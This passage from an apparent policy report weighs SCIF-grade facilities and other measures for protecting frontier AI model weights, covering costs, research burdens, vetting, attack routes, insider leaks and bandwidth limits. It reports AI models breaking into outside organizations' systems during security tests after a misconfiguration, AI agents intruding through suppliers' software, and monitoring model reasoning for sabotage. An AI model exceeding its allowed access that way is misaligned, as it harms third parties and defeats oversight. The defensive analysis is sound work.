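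Confidential computing offers those copies some protection without special walls. The weights are encrypted in transit and in storage, and the chip decrypts them only inside an isolated part of its hardware. Before it receives the key, the hardware must prove cryptographically which software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how this could protect both the model and users' data. NVIDIA has published a design that lets customers run a company's model on their own premises without seeing its weights.

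Confidential computing protects well against a curious cloud administrator but less well against someone who can open the server. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models for current commercial products exclude physical attacks, and the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor. A company that relies on confidential computing still needs good locks and guards, although it may not need a SCIF.

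Models that a company never releases fit the standard better. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so could in principle hold every copy in one or two hardened sites.

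However, an internal model may still be connected to other computers. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models, which must have had some path to outside computers. Employees also want to use the best model for their daily work, often from ordinary laptops. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company was talking about safety in general, but the point also applies to theft. Keeping a model internal protects its weights only if the company also cuts those connections and limits who can reach the machines.

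Some insiders favor a middle course, in which companies keep their most capable models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. RAND's slow and intermittent site would suit a mathematician who submits a problem and waits a day for a proof, but not a coding assistant that millions of people use all day. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a rival can use a model's outputs to train an imitation, so even slow answers reveal something about the model.

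If a company uses a model internally for six months before offering it to the public, a hardened site protects the weights during those six months, when they are furthest ahead of what rivals have, but much less afterward. That may justify the cost if the model can speed up AI research, because a thief would lose half a year of that advantage. It does little against someone willing to use an older model for a cyberattack.

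The company has to choose before training starts, because the first saved checkpoint already contains weights worth stealing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model, the first and longest stage of training, to allow for more security. The statement shows that a frontier lab will sometimes delay training for better security, but it doesn't include the length of the delay or what the company built in the meantime.

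### What a one-gigawatt site would cost

At MIRI's figure of $4 million per rack, 7,000 racks cost $28 billion. If the land, buildings, power and cooling cost another $12 million per megawatt, or $12 billion for a gigawatt, the total is $40 billion. That is probably low, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

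The developer Crusoe announced that its 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, would have about four million square feet of floor space. A one-gigawatt site might therefore have about three million, perhaps a third of it computer halls. The table applies the earlier prices for office SCIFs to these areas.

| Area built to the SCIF standard | Square feet | At $500 per square foot | At $1,000 per square foot | Share of $40 billion |
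|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every building | 3,000,000 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | 3.8 to 7.5% |
| Computer halls only | 1,000,000 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | 1.3 to 2.5% |
| One inference suite | 10,000 | $5 million | $10 million | Less than 0.1% |

Delay can cost more than construction. If investors expect 10 percent a year, tying up $40 billion for a month costs about $330 million. If the racks last five years, leaving them idle for a month also wastes about $470 million of their value. The total is about $800 million a month, so two to four months of delay cost as much as building the whole campus at SCIF prices. An 18-month wait would cost more than $14 billion.

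An owner can avoid much of this by ordering the racks later. Financing empty buildings without racks costs about $100 million a month. The owner should finish shielding tests and wall inspections before the racks arrive, even if that means paying for extra inspectors. IAPS also finds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

Under the same assumptions, stopping the whole site would cost about $1.1 million an hour. A manager who suspects a break-in during a training run may hesitate to halt the run for a search. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. The company should decide in advance who can order a stop, and that person should not be responsible for finishing the run on time.

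Office prices overstate the construction cost in some ways and understate it in others. They include desks, finishes and soundproof meeting rooms that a server hall does not need, and a basic building that the $12 billion already covers. Walls also cost less per square foot of floor as a room grows. A square suite of 10,000 square feet has 400 feet of outer wall, while a square hall of a million square feet has 4,000 feet, so the hall needs a tenth as much wall for each square foot of floor.

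However, a price based on offices doesn't include industrial power filters, treated coolant pipes or vetted repair crews. These costs depend on power and the number of racks rather than on floor area. ASHRAE expects racks that draw a megawatt each, and about 900 of them could replace the 7,000 in the example. The site might then need only a fraction of the floor area but use as much electricity and produce as much heat as before. A better estimate would price the filters, pipes, shielding and guards separately.

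Nevo estimates that full-scale government sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, but an ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs that much. Nevo gives neither a size in megawatts nor a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the money would go to security. The pilot sites that Nevo wants first would be far cheaper. A pilot with 100 racks would need about $400 million of hardware at the same price, and its accounts would show the costs of filters, guards and repairs, which nobody has yet published.

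## Research work inside a secure facility

A researcher in a secure AI lab could face rules from three sources, though critics often object to "SCIF conditions" as if a single rulebook imposed them all. ICD 705 covers the room itself. Clearance rules determine who may see classified information, so they do not apply to a company that has none. The draft SL5 Standard adds its own rules on networks, code and staff. A lab can adopt some of these rules without the others.

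| Burden | ICD 705 and Tech Spec | Government clearance rules | Draft SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other devices | Banned unless an official approves them | None | Ban on all wireless devices |
| No internet | No general ban; separate unclassified computers are possible | None | Complete air gap |
| Fixed place of work | SCI stays in accredited rooms | None | Access only from Red Zones, including city offices |
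| Escorts | For people without SCI access | None | For everyone below SenL-5 |
| Two-person rule | No general rule | None | Two authorized people in every Red Zone |
| Screening of software and data | Left to computer security rules | None | Staging area, screening and signed code |
| Vetting | SCI access required | Government investigation | Private investigation |
| Citizenship | US persons as designers and builders | US citizens, with rare exceptions | No rule yet |

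### Phones, doors and medical devices

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited 22 SCIFs at nine facilities for *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report on staff with disabilities. At all nine, the auditors found doors that took more force to open than the federal accessibility limit of five pounds. Eight facilities had electronic combination locks, which users must grasp and turn. At six, items such as door handles and keypads were more than 48 inches off the floor, too high for some wheelchair users.

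Some of these barriers come from the security rules. Officials told GAO that the doors are heavy partly because they have to close fully behind each person. Other barriers came from poor housekeeping, such as boxes and chairs that blocked the way at four facilities. Newer buildings were more likely to have accessible features, so a lab that builds a new facility can avoid many of these problems by installing automatic openers and lower keypads.

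Medical devices such as hearing aids and glucose monitors are harder to handle, because each agency runs its own security review. One agency keeps a list of more than 4,000 approved devices, while another decides case by case. Officials at seven of the ten agencies in the study said these differences could cause trouble for employees who need to work in another agency's SCIF.

The draft SL5 Standard is stricter than the government here. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones without mentioning a medical exception, although many hearing aids use Bluetooth. One intelligence agency, by contrast, has installed webcams at deaf officers' desks so that the officers can use sign language interpreters. An AI lab should copy the government's review process rather than the draft's flat ban.

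GAO warns that agencies may struggle to keep staff who cannot use their workspaces, but it did not count departures or measure output. Its sample also cannot represent all of the more than 10,000 federal SCIFs. The report provides good evidence that SCIFs exclude some people, but almost none about how much slower everyone else works in them.

Working without a phone would probably irritate most researchers but not seriously delay them. Someone who walks out four times a day to check messages, at five minutes each time, loses about 4 percent of an eight-hour day.

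### A fixed place of work

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Thiergart likewise expects that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near a data center. Both are informed opinions unsupported by a survey of engineers.

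These objections also apply more to a remote national project than to SCIF rules, which do not specify where a SCIF must be. Under the SL5 Standard, a researcher can work from a city office far from the weights, but cannot work from home or on a train, even to check a failing training run.

The entrance adds a small delay, and designing the facility with more vestibules shortens the queue. If 200 people arrive at once and each takes 20 seconds to pass through, the last one gets in after about 67 minutes with one vestibule, or about 17 minutes with four.

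Escorts could take far more staff time, because only staff vetted to SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without one. Suppose an office has 50 researchers and ten of them hold SenL-5. If one escort can watch four people, all ten would spend the day escorting the other 40.

### Bringing in software and data

AI researchers download code packages, papers and datasets throughout the day. With an air gap, someone has to deliberately bring each of these across the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting all outside data in a physically separate staging area. Software would scan it for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). People would then review all the flagged material or a sample of it.

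Reviewers cannot read every document the scanner flags in a large training set. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of a billion documents, reading those ten million at a minute each would take about 93 person-years. The lab could discard the flagged documents, which would do little harm to a collection of ordinary web pages. But safety researchers study jailbreaks and poisoned data, so the scanner would block the files they need. They would need an exemption and an isolated place to use those files.

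According to the draft, the best available scanners are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Scanning would therefore always delay researchers' requests but might not stop such an attack. A lab can reduce the delay by keeping an internal copy of the most common packages and papers and updating it every night, since most requests are probably for the same few thousand items.

### How long vetting takes

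Clearance times are the best-measured burden. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026) reports that contractors' employees waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. By the third quarter, according to ClearanceJobs, the waits had grown to 243 and 197 days. The Top Secret wait consisted of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. The first-quarter averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many people with family or colleagues abroad.

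The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a more favorable figure of 57 days for Top Secret investigations in the second quarter, the fastest in over a decade. That figure covers only the investigation and includes both government employees and contractors. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, which counts from the start of the application to the decision, describes the total time as still high but improving.

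Comparisons with earlier years are shaky because GAO found that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. GAO still sees a consistent trend toward longer waits for a first Top Secret clearance in its figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2025.

A Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, while the SL5 Task Force's target for switching to SL5 is six months from the decision. A lab that wants cleared staff therefore has to start the clearance process long before it needs them.

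A lab that relies on the SL5 Standard's private vetting does not join this queue, and the draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards while vetting is under way. The draft gives no estimate of how long vetting would take. The conditions of employment could matter as much as the wait. From SenL-3 upward, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they must accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Those restrictions would be hard to enforce in California, which voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

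### Foreign nationals

The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. A lab that required clearances would therefore lose many of its researchers, but nobody outside the labs can say how many, because the published figures don't measure this.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That group includes naturalized citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who studied abroad. It also cites a finding that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their undergraduate degree in China. AI Frontiers' figure of nearly half for top-tier researchers is also based on undergraduate degrees, not citizenship. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that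 Anthropic had 219 workers approved for H-1B visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count excludes employees with other visas or permanent residence.

Neither ICD 705 nor the SL5 Standard requires users of a private SCIF-grade room to be citizens. The draft leaves open how a company should screen non-citizens as thoroughly as citizens. Thiergart argues that the industry has no time to switch to an all-citizen staff and should treat anyone who can pass a new kind of vetting as an asset.

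The government can also restrict foreign staff without a SCIF. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

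According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic's foreign researchers had been without its best models for about two weeks. Just Security does not report how much work the company lost, so even this episode does not let us quantify the harm from excluding them.

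Just Security recommends graduated checks instead of a ban. Most employees would need only a basic screening, people who test unreleased models would need a review of their foreign ties, and the few who can move raw weights would face the most scrutiny. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs federal agencies to help AI companies protect their models, including with personnel vetting. If agencies follow through, this would fix the main weakness of private vetting, which is that companies lack access to intelligence files. Researchers from China would still be the hardest cases, because existing license exceptions do not cover them and the rules for defense technology presume that a license will be refused.

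### Does slower research defeat the purpose?

The case against SCIF conditions usually runs as follows:

1. SCIF conditions slow down AI research.
2. A lab that slows down loses its lead to rivals that do not.
3. Security was supposed to preserve that lead, so it defeats its own purpose.

The conditions almost certainly slow research to some extent, but the evidence for how much is testimony. Thiergart, who leads the SL5 effort and has no reason to exaggerate its drawbacks, says that the strict compartmentalization typical of government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs," without giving a figure. The scientists at Los Alamos, however, worked behind fences, with tight limits on whom they could talk to, and built an atomic bomb in about two years. But they had few other employers to choose from, and nobody knows how fast they would have gone without the restrictions.

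If steps that took a share *f* of a project's time now take *k* times as long, the whole project takes longer by a fraction *f*(*k* − 1) of its original time.

| Share of the work affected | Those steps take 1.5 times as long | Those steps take 3 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% longer | 20% longer |
| 30% | 15% longer | 60% longer |
| 70% | 35% longer | 140% longer |

According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is working with frontier labs to prototype mock SL5 data centers. The team could replace these guesses with measurements by giving similar groups of engineers the same tasks inside and outside these facilities.

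Whether a lab loses its lead when security slows it down depends on how likely theft would have been without that security. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and theft of its weights would wipe out the lead. Without strong security, the chance of theft is 50 percent, so the expected lead is three months. If security cuts the chance to 10 percent but delays the lab by *d* months, the expected lead is 0.9 × (6 − *d*). The lab is better off as long as *d* is less than about 2.7 months, or 11 percent of a two-year project. If the chance of theft without strong security was only 15 percent, the lab is better off only if the delay is less than about ten days.

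The probabilities are invented, but critics who count only the delay implicitly assume there is no chance of theft. Their argument is stronger when the rival is another American company. If one lab slows down and a careless competitor overtakes it, foreign spies will steal from the competitor instead. This is a good reason to apply the rules to all frontier labs at once rather than to none.

The conclusion also depends on the goal being to stay ahead. A government may care more about keeping terrorists, who are not in the race, from getting a model that can help build biological weapons. A lab that finishes second but keeps its weights secure would still meet that goal.

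### Fewer people near the weights

Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not put the whole company in a SCIF. Nevo said most of a lab's work does not need direct access to the full frontier model's weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. This is plausible, because someone who tests a model's behavior or writes training data can send requests through a restricted interface without accessing the weights. But the article cites no lab to confirm how much of the work needs direct access.

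The draft SL5 Standard only partly follows this idea. Inside a Weight Enclave, Thiergart and colleagues allow only signed code and ban interactive coding. In the broader SL5 Network, researchers can quickly try out code that has not had a full human review. This removes much of the friction from daily programming, but the phone ban, escorts and air gap remain because anyone connected to that network must sit in a Red Zone. Nevo's answer therefore fits RAND's scheme better than the draft. The drafters could reduce this mismatch by letting staff in ordinary secure offices use a narrow, monitored interface to the model, though this would give attackers another route in.

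Another reply, from the task force, is that labs should prepare the buildings and vet the staff now, but apply the full rules only when their models become valuable enough to justify them. This spares labs years of lost productivity on models that few states would risk much to steal.

A lab that waits to switch could do so too late, after a spy has copied the weights or gained lasting access to the network. It would also be switching when a delay does the most harm. Thiergart argues that once AI is automating AI research, a setback of days or weeks from sabotage might be permanent. If so, a setback of the same length from new security procedures might be too. A lab can reduce this danger by having one team work under the full rules for a month each year, so that staff learn the procedures and the lab finds the worst bottlenecks early.

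### The hard case of interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its answers, which they cannot do through an interface that returns only text. They typically record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing a sentence, then examine them, change a few lines of code and try again.

The ban on interactive coding directly impedes this way of working. In an ordinary lab, a researcher can make 20 five-minute attempts to find a pattern in less than two hours. If every code change needs an hour of testing and signing, the same search takes nearly three working days. Most of these researchers' work would fall into the worst column of the table above, or beyond it.

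Moving the data out of the enclave does not help. A model with 100 layers that produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per layer generates about 3.3 megabytes of activations for every token. A million tokens yield 3.3 terabytes, more than the two-terabyte weight file. The draft's limit on outgoing data assumes that the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out. Interpretability research does not meet this assumption, and the draft says a lab needs other controls in such cases.

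A lab has several partial solutions:

- It can sign a flexible toolkit once and let researchers change the settings freely. This speeds up routine measurements but not new methods, and an attacker might combine approved operations in a harmful way.
- Researchers can explore ideas on weaker models outside the enclave and use the protected model only to confirm them. They would miss anything that appears only in the most capable model.
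- It can add a sealed room like the one RAND describes, where a small group may run any code they like.

The sealed room is the best of these options for new research, and the SL5 Standard should make an explicit exception for it. Researchers inside would still face nearly all the burdens of a SCIF, but they could work at a normal pace. Without the exception, the rules would do the most damage to a field that may help detect whether a model is deceiving its developers.

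### When AI agents do the research

Most of the burdens in this section, such as phone bans, commutes and citizenship rules, fall on people and not on AI agents. In the kind of lab that Thiergart and colleagues envision, models write experiments and run them in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. In the earlier table, a lab where people do 70 percent of the work and take 1.5 times as long loses 35 percent. If agents take over more of the work and people do only 10 percent, the loss falls to 5 percent.

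The agents run into different limits because they can produce far more code than people can check. If they submit 2,000 programs a day for use inside the enclave and each needs 15 minutes of human review, the lab needs 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Another AI system could review the programs, but according to the draft, attackers may write code designed to fool such a reviewer.

The outgoing link is a tighter constraint. Suppose 10,000 agents in the broader network rely on a model inside the enclave, which sends each of them 50 tokens a second. At about 4.5 bytes per token, that is roughly 190 gigabytes a day. A link fast enough for this traffic could also carry a two-terabyte model out of the enclave in a little over ten days.

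The draft suggests sending out only high-level plans and letting less capable models carry them out. If the plans make up 1 percent of the text, stealing the model through the link would take almost three years. The drawback is that weaker agents would run the lab's experiments. The draft also suggests removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. That saves bandwidth, but people who monitor the model for signs of sabotage want to read that reasoning. The lab would therefore have to put the monitors, and the people who investigate their alerts, inside the enclave.

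## Protection against network attackers and insiders

The walls, alarms and guards that ICD 705 requires do not stop a thief who copies model weights over the internet. The value of those measures therefore depends on which routes thieves are likely to use, and on whether closing one route leads them to try another.

### Which attack routes the standard covers

RAND compiled its 2024 list of attack routes from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. RAND included a route if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought such attacks were likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The list, which Nevo reprints, has 38 routes in nine categories. RAND did not rate ICD 705 against these routes, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from what the rules require.

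| Category | Typical routes | Effect of ICD 705 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Software flaws, including ones unknown to the software's maker | Untouched | No rule covers the software on a server |
| Compromising credentials | Phishing, guessed or exposed passwords | Untouched, except for overheard passwords | A stolen login works wherever the network reaches |
| Undermining access control | Flawed encryption, deliberate back doors | Untouched | The rules protect door readers, not server logins |
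| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings, less secure copies elsewhere | Untouched | Accreditation covers one facility |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers | Untouched | The thief uses the model's own software or service |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Crossing an air gap, leaked emissions, wiretaps | Hinders | Shielding, soundproofing and device rules |
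| Unauthorized physical access | Intruders, planted devices, armed break-ins | Blocks a lone burglar, hinders an armed team | Walls, alarms and guards |
| Supply chain | Tampered equipment or code, vendors with inside information | Mostly untouched | The rules cover builders and building work, not servers |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates | Hinders | Entry and device rules, but no limit on what staff do at a keyboard |

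The first five categories contain 20 of the 38 routes. This count does not measure danger, because phishing, which criminals do every day, and a military takeover each count as one route.

The verdicts also change if the lab disconnects its servers from outside networks. Someone abroad can't use a phished password to reach a disconnected server, so the thief has to get into the room or recruit someone who works there. ICD 705 protects that room, though it does not require the air gap.

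### Separate rules for the computers

The separate rules for computers inside a SCIF start with ICD 503, a 2008 directive from the Director of National Intelligence on how intelligence agencies should manage the risks of their information systems. An official weighs the remaining risk of each system and decides whether it may operate.

Agencies choose protections for a system using CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. They separately rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The three ratings determine a starting set of controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalog that the draft SL5 Standard also builds on.

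A lab that followed this method would rate confidentiality high for its weights, and integrity too if it feared sabotage. It could rate availability lower for a model that only its own researchers use, and then accept slow links and planned outages, but it couldn't do this for a public chatbot.

Because the two sets of rules are separate, a compliant room can hold a badly secured server. A lab could build Wall B, encrypt its alarm line and keep guards five minutes away, then install an internet-connected server that still has its factory password and lacks a security patch the manufacturer released two years ago. An inspector working from the Tech Spec would check where the cable passes through the wall and whether it has a label, but would have no reason to try the password.

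A well-configured server can still be in a room that is easy to break into. SP 800-53 has a family of physical controls, but it does not specify how thick walls must be or how quickly guards must arrive. A lab needs rules for these physical protections as well as for securing its servers. A wall that passes inspection stays strong for years, but servers need continual attention because a newly published flaw can make them vulnerable overnight.

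### The skeptic's argument

Skeptics of SCIF-grade buildings argue that labs should spend their money elsewhere, because most thieves come through networks, software suppliers or people, and walls stop none of these. The defense contractors who ranked electromagnetic leakage below cyberattacks and insiders were making a version of this argument.

The first premise has good support. Nevo writes that software vulnerabilities account for a major portion of data intrusions and that people are among the most common targets. The two known leaks of leading models also support it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a Mistral model. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably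 both, as the irreversible leak of one of the best models of its time. Thicker walls at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because outsiders already had copies.

However, known cases are a biased sample. Both leakers made the weights public, while a foreign intelligence service would keep a successful theft secret. The known cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about careless partners and criminals, but very little about the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

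The second premise is true of walls but not of the whole standard. An employee who copies weights onto a drive still has to carry it out, and a search at the door can find it. Device rules also make it harder to smuggle malicious software into an isolated room.

The conclusion depends on the building and the software competing for the same money, as they do at a small company. A frontier lab can pay for both, because building the computer halls at SCIF prices adds about 1 to 3 percent to the cost of the one-gigawatt site described earlier. The lab is more likely to run short of security specialists, who can't redesign the network while they are supervising construction.

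### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

An intrusion that became public in October 2026 supports the skeptics. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Washington Post, Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. The agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Cathedral's researchers reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models.

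Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The systems they reached held some business contact details and basic account records, but no model weights, AI code or customer conversations. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

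Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defenses around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from connected outside software was common, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

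Both accounts describe the same route, which ICD 705 does not address. A SCIF-grade hall around Anthropic's servers would have left the sales software just as exposed. The draft SL5 Standard would have protected sensitive research messages if Anthropic had kept them on an isolated network, but that protection would have come from the network isolation rather than the physical construction.

The safety of the weights is harder to judge. Anthropic's account suggests that its internal barriers held. But if Cathedral deliberately limited its access, as it says it did, nobody learned how far a real thief could have gone from the same starting point.

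### An air gap needs a perimeter, and a check

Defenders of the SCIF rules can answer that the strongest network defense, an air gap, is partly physical, because it keeps out a remote hacker only as long as nobody carries something across it. Iran kept the control computers at its Natanz uranium plant off the internet, yet the Stuxnet worm reached them and damaged centrifuges around 2009, probably after someone brought it in on a USB drive. A ban on portable devices, enforced by searches, directly addresses this route.

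A physical perimeter cannot make up for a missing air gap. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. Lowenstein, a law firm, explains that the test instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had actually left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, whose test environment it was, knew this until extra monitoring revealed it. The earliest incident dated from April. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions.

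Anthropic says the tests ran on machines separate from its internal systems, so the episode did not put its weights at risk. But it shows that a frontier lab and a specialist security firm can both be wrong for months about whether a computer is isolated. Walls would not have corrected the mistake, but physical rules can make such a mistake easier to find, because an inspector can trace every cable that leaves a room, while someone can change a network setting without leaving any visible sign. A lab should have both the cables and the network settings checked, and should also try to reach the internet from inside.

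A breach at two intelligence agencies in November 2026 is more encouraging for isolation. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that hackers got into an unclassified system for intelligence from public sources. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person who said that the disruption did not affect classified systems. If that is right, the hackers breached the agencies' less protected system but not their isolated ones. Most of that protection comes from keeping the networks separate, and SCIFs help by making it hard for anyone to connect them. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from anonymous sources on the day the breach became public.

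### Do attackers turn to buildings?

Another reply is that attackers will use physical routes once the network becomes too difficult, as Russian military intelligence has done. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four of its officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The trunk of their rental car held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. American prosecutors later alleged that the service sent such teams abroad when hacking from Russia did not give it the access it wanted.

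Cathedral also changed routes when its direct attacks failed, but it moved to a supplier's software rather than a building. Most attackers will probably also stay remote while any easy remote route remains, because physical attacks are slower and expose them to arrest. The officers in The Hague didn't need to enter their target's building either, since its wireless signal reached the parking lot. The SL5 Standard's ban on wireless equipment would protect better against that team than steel mesh would.

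This suggests an order of priorities. Suppose a lab faces a 40 percent chance of theft over its network and an independent 5 percent chance of theft through its building or the people inside it. The second column shows the same lab after it cuts the network risk to 4 percent.

| | Weak network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance of theft | 43% | 8.8% |
| After halving the network risk | 24% | 6.9% |
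| After halving the building risk | 41.5% | 6.4% |

Stronger physical security achieves almost nothing while the network is weak, but once the network is hardened, it helps slightly more than further network hardening, even if attackers keep using the same methods. If they change methods, the building risk rises above 5 percent and physical security becomes even more valuable. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one risk is much larger than the other.

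A lab that an ordinary criminal group could still hack should therefore fix its network first, as the skeptic argues. But it should start planning the building in the meantime, because design, construction and inspection take years, while a team can change many software controls in weeks. If the lab starts construction only after securing its network, the building may be its weakest point for two or three years.

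The time argument also has limits. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Some of these companies sell security products, but if they are even roughly right, a building that opens in 2029 will not help against the first wave of attacks, and senior security staff should spend most of their time on the network now.

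*Security Architecture Overview*, part of the draft SL5 Standard, warns that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that a lab cannot influence a manufacturer's plans after the fact. Buildings are slow too, so a skeptic who would rather spend the money on better chips has to start just as early.

### Three insiders with clearances

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira each took classified files out of guarded facilities and leaked them. All three had passed government background investigations, and the files came from networks separate from the public internet.

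Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables while working in a SCIF at a US base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. Manning wrote the files onto rewritable discs that looked like music albums and carried them out. Soldiers often brought in music and films, so the discs did not attract attention. The main failure was poor control of removable media. The computers had working disc burners, and nobody noticed that one analyst was downloading whole databases. In an online chat, Manning blamed "weak servers, weak logging, weak physical security."

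Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency, partly as a system administrator. In 2012 and 2013 he copied as many as 1.5 million files, according to the House intelligence committee. Administrators move files as part of their job, so the copying could pass for ordinary work. Reuters reported that the agency had not yet installed its newest insider-detection software at the Hawaii site. The agency had let one administrator do too much alone, and afterward it announced a two-person rule for administrators.

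Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts, and posted classified material to the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. Teixeira first typed out passages, then took printed documents home and photographed them. Supervision failed more than any technical measure. Air Force investigators found that colleagues had seen Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and looking at material unrelated to the job, but that some supervisors did not report it properly. They also found that staff sometimes worked alone for hours and that there were no controls to monitor printing.

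Some of these methods would not work for model weights. At 500 numbers to a page, printing a trillion weights would take two billion pages, and a two-terabyte model would fill almost 2,900 ordinary compact discs. But memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold up to two terabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, an administrator could fill one in about five and a half hours, less than a single shift.

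The Snowden case is therefore the closest to a theft of weights, because it combined broad access to files with a job that made copying look normal. A lab can make such a theft harder in several ways:

- It can disable the ports on its servers, so that a memory card has nowhere to go.
- It can keep the weights encrypted outside the chips that use them, so that an administrator can move the files but not read them.
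- It can require a second person to approve any bulk copy, and send alerts to a team the administrator does not control.
- It can search people at the exit.

Only the exit search is part of the SCIF rules, and a lab can add one to almost any building with controlled doors. The insider cases therefore partly support both sides. They show that an air gap does not protect against the people inside it, which is a reason to control the door, but also that cleared staff can take data out of an accredited room if nobody restricts what they can do on the computers.

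If government investigators cleared all three leakers, a company that relies on private checks has even less reason to trust any one employee with the whole model. However, we can't infer how often SCIF rules fail from three famous leaks, because nobody can count the insiders the rules have discouraged or the spies who were never caught.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

*Security Architecture Overview* calls for a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth at the edge of each Weight Enclave, which should prevent theft of the weights even if other defenses fail.

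The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the link. At 100 kilobits per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years. The last column shows how much useful text the same link can carry, at 4.5 bytes per token.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 28 million |
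| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 280,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 28,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 2,800 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 280 |

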